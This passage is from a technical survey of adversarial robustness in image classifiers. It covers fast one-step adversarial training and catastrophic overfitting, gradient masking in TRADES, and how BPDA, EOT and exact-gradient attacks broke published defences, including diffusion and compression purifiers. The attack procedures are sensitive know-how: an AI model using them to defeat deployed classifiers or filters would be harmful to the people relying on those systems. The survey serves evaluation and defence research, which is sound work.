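*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived one-step training, which by then seemed a dead end, by using a different random start. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 changes each input value by exactly 0 or ±ε, because its two moves either cancel or add up. Wong and colleagues instead drew each entry of the starting δ uniformly from −ε to ε, took one signed step, and clipped the result to the budget. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

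| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random point | ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point | 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random point | 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 0.25ε | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a suitable step size, one-step training reached 45% robust accuracy, within five points of PGD training. It took about 6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for PGD training with the same fast learning schedule.

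Wong and colleagues also measured robustness without relying on attacks. They used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to compute the share of digits that small MNIST networks classified correctly under every change within ε = 0.1. The share was 96.8% after one-step training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore reach either the robust solution or the degenerate one.

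In both failures in the table, robust accuracy rose for a while and then suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping just before the collapse preserved some of the robustness. Training from the clean image then gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone tracking only the training attack, but accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to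 0.0%.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the training examples more varied, since FGSM from the clean image reaches only the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting network kept 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not explain why the random start works.

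They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the change. For a start drawn uniformly from the budget and a step of size α, the average L2 length of the change to d input values is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With α = 1.25ε, this length is 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM from the clean image. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter changes, so the attack works better. At ε = 8/255, the random start shortens the change about as much as cutting the FGSM step to 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full FGSM step. All three figures come from training that stopped before any collapse.

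The same argument implies that the random start only shifts the problem to larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the largest budget at which training worked rose from 6/255 to 9/255 with the random start, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

### Keeping gradients aligned

FGSM is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

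average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

The alignment was about 0.85 before training began, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse. For a very wide one-layer convolutional network, the usual random initial weights provably give an alignment of at least 0.5. So one-step training starts with a gradient that FGSM can use, which helps explain why the training works at first.

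Collapse occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not identify any such filter in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as alignment falls. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

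| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. The AutoAttack suite lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 44.54%, a typical drop for that suite, which confirmed that the robustness was real. GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training three times slower than FGSM training. At 8/255, two-step PGD did slightly better than GradAlign and needs only about one and a half times as many backward passes as FGSM training. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step PGD collapsed in some of the five runs.

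On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these compute-intensive runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The collapse in close-up

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by approach, such as adding noise or adapting the attack's step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings.

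Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights every few batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Robustness collapsed over about 75 batches, a small part of one epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did.

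A weak multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell sharply. Three such steps from the clean image can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255.

Pan also measured how the training loss changes between a robust model and the collapsed one. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout training. Pan moved in a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. This directly supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument, because the loss was nearly the same for both solutions, so minimising it did not push the model back to the robust one.

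Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. It is added to a one-step method with extra loss terms that keep the logits of clean and altered images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On one run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points but 7.94% with a threshold of 10, because the running average had also drifted by the time of the later reset.

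Four successful runs are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset cannot restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually loses it too. In one failed run of the underlying method, robustness on the test images disappeared but validation accuracy under PGD stayed high, so nothing would have triggered the reset.

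Two other accounts concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response in a model. This resembles label leaking, in which the attack's pattern reveals the correct label. Both accounts are compatible with a distorted gradient, and neither establishes which change comes first.

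### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD examples in 2017, and the robustness they obtained has held up. The best attack in their public CIFAR-10 challenge left the model with 44.71% accuracy, about a point below the 45.8% they first reported. In benchmark results that Pan reports, a ResNet-18 trained the same way has 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 50.49% with averaged weights. Pan's one-step method matches the 50.49% and took about half as long to train.

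The distortion in the one-dimensional example would not stop PGD for long. PGD starts at random points and recomputes the gradient as it moves, so a network would have to distort the gradient across much of the allowed region, not only beside the clean image. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) compared the average losses under FGSM and PGD on a wide CIFAR-10 network. During FGSM training, the two losses were close after 4,000 batches but far apart after 60,000. During PGD training, they were close at both points.

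Vivek and Babu also found that the PGD-trained network's loss rose steadily as the FGSM budget grew, while the FGSM-trained network's loss did not. One of their remedies penalises any difference between the logits for FGSM examples and those for multi-step examples, so training no longer favours weakening only the FGSM attack.

Multi-step training is safer because its attack comes closer to maximising the loss, but it can still collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, two-step PGD training collapsed at ε = 16/255, and so did "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by updating the image and the weights from the same backward pass.

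### When ten steps are not enough

TRADES is a widely used form of multi-step training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Its loss is

L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f gives the model's class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, and a larger β gives robustness more weight.

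In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces a model with masked gradients, even though it trains on ten-step examples. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8/255. The table compares two runs that differed only in their random seed. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is one of AutoAttack's four parts.

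| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network had higher accuracy than the other under PGD, but only about half the other's accuracy under AutoAttack. The success of Square Attack points to masked gradients, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not do so much better than one that does. Li and colleagues, like many others, kept the version of the model with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. This makes the problem worse, because it favours a model whose gradients make PGD less effective.

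A run counted as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes instead of 100, only 1 of 18 runs was unstable. TRADES can therefore give sound results, but one run's robustness under PGD is not enough to tell whether it has.

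Li and colleagues trace the fault to the second term of the loss. The attack is designed to increase the distance between the outputs for clean and altered images, while training is designed to reduce it. Training can do this by making the distance hard to increase using gradients. Logit pairing, an earlier defence that also pulled these outputs together, had a similar weakness. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy on the training attack's examples exceeded accuracy on clean images, as it had under label leaking. Li and colleagues attribute this to a jagged loss surface on which gradient attacks get stuck, rather than to the network having learned to recognise a pattern.

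To detect the fault during training, they check whether the attack has finished its work. If g is the gradient at the point where the attack stops, the measure is

ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ.

This is the further gain possible within the budget, as estimated by a linear approximation at that point. It is zero when every input value with a non-zero gradient is already at the end of its range that favours the attack. In unstable runs it rose sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

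Some runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large update to the weights. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever the measure passed a threshold. They also did not select models from epochs in which the measure was high. Across the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50% under PGD but rose from 12.92% to 19.99% under AutoAttack.

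## Defences that also stop ordinary multi-step attacks

A multi-step attack can recover from a misleading first gradient, but not from gradients that are useless everywhere. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the classifier. Pixels at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all become 0.5. Tiny changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is exactly zero, and PGD that starts at 0.52 stays there however many steps it takes. But an attacker who raises the pixel by 0.04, to 0.56, does change what the classifier receives, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6.

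Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the name obfuscated gradients to gradient masking that also makes standard multi-step attacks fail. They use it for masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns during training. They found three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors such as a saturated softmax.
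- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit, because the defence chains together a very long series of computations.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues' thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The code jumps at each threshold and is constant in between, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

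Ordinary PGD cannot run on such a model, so the designers wrote a multi-step attack that works on the encoded values. Under that attack, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on examples from the attack raised this to 80%. Athalye and colleagues noticed that one of the designers' results suggested the attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy from 80% to 67%, although an attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who cannot.

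### BPDA: a smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model. The forward pass computes the loss from the input, and the backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. For a defence that combines an operation g with a classifier f, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, it replaces the problematic derivative of g with the derivative of a smooth function s, where s(x) ≈ g(x).

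1. Run the current input x through the real g and then through f, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate through f to get the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Backpropagate that gradient through s instead of g.
4. Take a PGD step with the result, project onto the budget, and go back to instruction 1.

If g only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, and the simplest stand-in is s(x) = x. The derivative of this identity function is 1, so instruction 3 changes nothing and the attack uses

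∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, let the loss be u², where u is the rounded value, and let the attacker move the pixel by up to 0.04 in steps of 0.02.

| Steps taken | Pixel | Rounded value | Loss | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.2 |

The first step has no visible effect, but it moves the pixel closer to the threshold at 0.55, and the second step moves it across. The BPDA gradient is wrong for the defended model at 0.52, where the loss is flat, but it is useful because it gives the direction in which the loss rises over a longer distance.

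The forward pass has to keep the real operation. If the attacker removed the rounding from both passes, the computed loss would rise to 0.29 at a pixel value of 0.54, and the attack might stop and appear to have succeeded while the defended classifier still received 0.5. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the operation on both passes was far less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work against another defence. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than usual because each step is slightly inaccurate.

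To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the entry at threshold k/10 with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which is zero below the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. The attack cut accuracy from the claimed 50% to 0% at ε = 0.031, and to 1% at half that budget. It cut the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model, which had no encoding, kept 47% in the same study, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used to generate the training examples.

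### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Xie and colleagues' defence for ImageNet classifiers produces stochastic gradients. It resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The attacker may know the procedure but not which combination the defence will use.

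The designers tried attacks on the undefended classifier, a single fixed combination, and a small fixed set of combinations. The last attack was the strongest and left the model with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

An attacker does not need to cover all the combinations. Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss over the defence's randomness, and estimates its gradient from a few samples. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

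∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)],

where t is one random transformation and E is the average over all of them.

1. Draw k random transformations.
2. Apply each to the current input and compute the gradient of the loss, backpropagating through the transformation as well as the classifier.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Take a PGD step with the average, project onto the budget, and go back to instruction 1 with fresh draws.

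Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.01 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. Taking more steps would also average out some of the noise if each step used a fresh draw, but not if every step reused the same set of draws, because the image would then fit those draws ever more closely.

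Athalye and colleagues attribute the designers' 32.8% to this overfitting. Their own EOT attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 and made the model predict the chosen target class on every image. They counted a success only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

### PixelDefend and very deep computations

Backpropagation through a long chain of computations multiplies the gradient by a factor at each stage. If the factor is 0.9 at each of 1,000 stages, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If it is 1.1, the product is about 10⁴¹, which is too large to store in 32 bits.

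PixelDefend cleans the input with a generative model, which has learned how probable different images are. It works through the image, looking for the most probable version within a small distance of the input, and passes the result to the classifier. Song and colleagues, who designed it, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation.

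BPDA avoids the long chain because it runs the cleaning procedure only on the forward pass. It lowered accuracy to 9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of the generative model, for which trained weights were available, so the system they attacked differed slightly from the original. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

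They also describe a way to repair the attack, called reparameterisation. If the defence first moves every input to the nearest image that a generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's outputs. If that step worked perfectly, it would leave these images unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through it.

Defense-GAN projects handwritten digits onto the outputs of a generative network, but the generator can itself produce adversarial digits. These were only slightly further from the originals than the ones that fooled an undefended model (a mean distance of 0.0027 instead of 0.0019, on a scale normalised for image size). The real Defense-GAN finds the nearest output only approximately, which altered these digits and spoiled the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of digits. Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy therefore came from a flaw in its search, and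 projection itself gave no protection.

### Nine defences from one conference

The four defences above came from a survey of one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team reported breaking six of those defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

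| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
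| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. But the results do show that the defences' own papers overestimated robustness, because each attack kept to the threat model in the paper concerned. Both defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

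Some of the designers objected. The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's neighbours are distributed around it, said they had not intended it as a defence. But they had argued in their paper that it could detect adversarial examples and was hard to evade, and Athalye and colleagues tested that claim. The designers of image quilting, an input transformation that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs, said it might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. That may be true, but such an attacker is weaker than the white-box attacker in the study.

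### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Purification defences clean the input with a generative or compression model before classifying it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early examples. Since 2022 researchers have mostly used diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise in small steps. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, adds random noise to the input to mask any adversarial pattern, then removes the noise over dozens of steps. Because the method is random and very deep, it has two of the gradient problems found in 2018.

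Every denoising step runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of all the steps at once and runs out of memory, so evaluators have tried four ways around the problem:

- BPDA with the identity function ignores the purifier on the backward pass.
- The adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation, which needs little memory but is only as accurate as the numerical solver.
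- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker backpropagates through those.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only the image after each step, then recomputes the rest one step at a time on the way back. It gives the exact gradient at the cost of extra computing time.

The choice of attack makes a large difference. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared BPDA with attacks that backpropagated through the purifier itself, or through the surrogate when memory ran out. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first three purifiers remove noise step by step, and DISCO uses a different kind of image model.

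| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Lee and Kim list 74.38% for DiffPure under the adjoint method, which its designers had used. BPDA was the weaker attack on all four defences, although several of their designers had treated it as the strongest available.

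BPDA fails here because the identity function is a poor approximation of a diffusion model, which adds new detail that differs on each run. It is a fair approximation of JPEG compression, which returns nearly the same pixels. A network trained to imitate the diffusion purifier may work no better. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, trained one and used it for BPDA on 100 ImageNet images. Accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 69%, compared with 68% on the clean images.

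### DiffBreak and the incorrect gradients

Exact methods can also be implemented incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) inspected earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers, including those that used checkpointing, and reported faults in all the implementations.

Some attacks averaged over too few random draws, because standard attack software purified the samples one at a time and using more draws took too long. In others, a rounding difference probably made the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different time points from the forward pass. Code that does not replay the same random noise on both passes can also distort the gradient for certain purifiers. One attack implemented the surrogate method incorrectly.

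The most serious fault affected guided purifiers, which repeatedly compare the image they are building with the original input and nudge it closer. This guidance gives the input a second path to influence the result, and earlier code left that path out of the gradient. Including it requires differentiating through a gradient, which standard software does not do by default.

Kassis and colleagues first corrected only the attack's gradients and kept the usual test, which purifies the final adversarial image once. DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images fell from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05% with ten attack steps, and GDMP's fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. Lee and Kim had already brought DiffPure to a similar accuracy, 46.84%, with an approximate gradient, though they used 200 steps.

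The purifier MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Gradients can therefore reach the input only through the guidance path, which earlier attacks left out, so those attacks had no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues restored the guidance path, accuracy was 25.78% if the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% if any single error among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

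### How many purifications to count

Those two figures differ because of the scoring rule. Suppose a random defence misclassifies a certain adversarial image in one purification out of five. If the test uses a single purification, the image counts as correct 80% of the time. If the test requires ten correct answers in a row, that falls to 11%, and if it takes a majority vote over ten purifications, it rises to about 97%.

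Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a single test understates the danger, because an attacker can often submit the same input again. Kassis and colleagues add that in settings such as spam filtering, the attacker can retry indefinitely. But Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that stopping an attack the first time a purification happens to fail can make the attack look stronger than it is. The right rule depends on whether the real system answers from one purification or combines several, and on how often it lets people retry.

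Both scores appear in Kassis and colleagues' main results on CIFAR-10, from attacks of up to 100 steps at ε = 8/255.

| Purifier | Gradient | All ten purifications correct | Majority of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

DiffPure classified all ten purifications of a clean image correctly 89.06% of the time, so randomness alone does not explain the 17.19%. With a majority vote, DiffPure kept some robustness. Du and colleagues got a similar result with a different classifier and their own checkpointing code. Averaging the outputs of 50 purifications, they measured 42.75% for a DiffPure-type defence. In the same tests, a purifier based on an energy model, which cleans images by a noisy search for more probable ones, scored only 6.08%.

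Researchers also disagree about whether EOT is the right attack on these defences. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications mixes useful gradients with unhelpful ones, and propose focusing on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran this selective attack with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, DiffPure kept 38.28% accuracy, a difference of three images from plain averaging. GDMP kept 25.39%, compared with 16.80% in the table, so the selective attack was clearly weaker against it. Plain averaging therefore seems adequate when the gradients are correct.

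A different kind of attack reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%. Kassis and colleagues replaced the L∞ budget with a limit on perceptual difference, as measured by a neural network, and made smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels. The result shows that DiffPure's protection is specific to one type of change. It does not contradict the 39.45%, because the smooth changes may exceed 8/255 at individual pixels.

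### Purification tests in 2026

Exact gradients have become common in tests of image purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through the full purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the kind of web pages that AI agents read. It computes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Even then, running the attack longer on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points.

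Some evaluators still use approximations to save computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses identity BPDA with eight draws and 20 steps because backpropagating through the purifier takes too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy for a new image purifier under 20 steps of BPDA, well above the previous best of 39.16%. Its purifier is deterministic, so the attack needs no averaging, but given BPDA's record on other purifiers, the figure is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with gradients through the purifier.

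### Fifty passes of JPEG

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include adversarial changes. An earlier study by Räber's group had suggested that compressing and restoring an image many times protects better than doing so once. Räber and colleagues tested this in 2025 on an ImageNet classifier with ε = 8/255. Because JPEG rounds its numbers, they used a smooth version of it to compute gradients. They varied how many passes the attack's gradient went through. Without an attack, accuracy was 80.6% with no passes, 71.5% with one pass and 69.9% with 50.

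| JPEG passes in the defence | JPEG passes in the attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.9% |
| none | 25 | 78.9% |

An attack computed through all 50 passes of the defence achieved almost nothing, but an attack computed through a single pass defeated the 50-pass defence nearly as thoroughly as the one-pass defence. The last row confirms that the long chain of passes had ruined the gradient, because an attack computed through 25 passes hardly hurt even an undefended classifier, which PGD normally breaks easily.

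Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images, masked its gradients after just one pass. Accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Even 400-step attacks did no better than attacks that replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers. BPDA with the identity function lowered accuracy to 10.94%, and a stand-in network trained to imitate Hyperprior lowered it to 0.98%. The same kind of stand-in had failed on a diffusion model, and it probably succeeded here because Hyperprior is deterministic and so easier to imitate.

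### Compression models that resisted

Compression models trained to produce realistic pictures were the most robust. Where these models have discarded the original detail, they fill in plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree. Räber and colleagues compared two settings of one model, CRDR, using exact gradients at ε = 4/255.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.14% | 62.02% |
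| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

They conclude that realism gives real robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. Several results support this. Accuracy levelled off as the number of steps grew, and at ε = 16/255 it fell to 1.30% in the high-realism setting, so the gradients lead to adversarial examples. The loss surface was about equally jagged at both settings, and BPDA did no better than the exact gradient at ε = 4/255.

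They acknowledge that some masking remains. When the defence applied CRDR several times, the best attack again used fewer passes than the defence. They also cite a result at 16/255 in which BPDA with a trained stand-in reduced accuracy to 7.98%, while the exact gradient reduced it only to 13.93%. That comparison is unfair, because the BPDA attack took 100 steps and the exact-gradient attack took 10. With 100 steps, the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

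Realistic diffusion models might do better still, but they are extremely slow to attack. Räber and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with exact gradients and EOT on a diffusion purifier shortened to nine steps, and could attack only about 16 images a day on each high-end A100 processor. Accuracy under this attack was about 20% at ε = 8/255, on a sample of only 64 images.

A purifier that resists direct attack may still fail against adversarial examples made on a similar one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with EOT on one fast diffusion purifier and tested the resulting examples on other purifiers that used filtering, compression or diffusion. The attack needed no gradients from these targets, and its examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at ε = 4/255. That average includes simple filters and JPEG, which are weak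 defences anyway.

Purification also did not help models that were already robust. Räber and colleagues placed high-realism CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Under PGD at ε = 4/255, the classifiers' accuracy was 58–71% without CRDR and 52–67% with it. All eleven lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images, perhaps because compression discards details that robust classifiers use.

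## Step counts, restarts and the choice of loss

Several of the results for purifiers depended on how long the attack ran, and the same is true for models with ordinary, exact gradients. "PGD" names a family of attacks, so an evaluator has to choose the number of steps, their size, the number of restarts and the loss. Any of these choices can change the measured accuracy by tens of percentage points. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with five restarts on a CIFAR-10 model defended by bilateral adversarial training. With the same loss, the model kept 54.84% accuracy when the steps were ε/10 long and 35.15% when they were 2ε long. On most other models the longer step made the attack weaker, so no single step size is best for every model.

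### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that pulls together the logits for a clean image and its adversarial version. Their training loss is

J + λ · average of D(f(x), f(x̃)),

where J is the usual loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, f gives the logits, x̃ is the adversarial version of x, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it is nearly the same picture as the original. Kannan and colleagues expected this extra information to help the network ignore meaningless detail.

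"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack on ImageNet with ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing term. Every attack it used targeted a particular wrong class, took at most 10 steps and moved each pixel by at most 2 levels per step. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 20 levels, so from some random starts the attack could not reach the far end of the allowed 32-level range.

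Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of steps in the team's own evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues therefore did not directly test the model behind the 27.9% figure.

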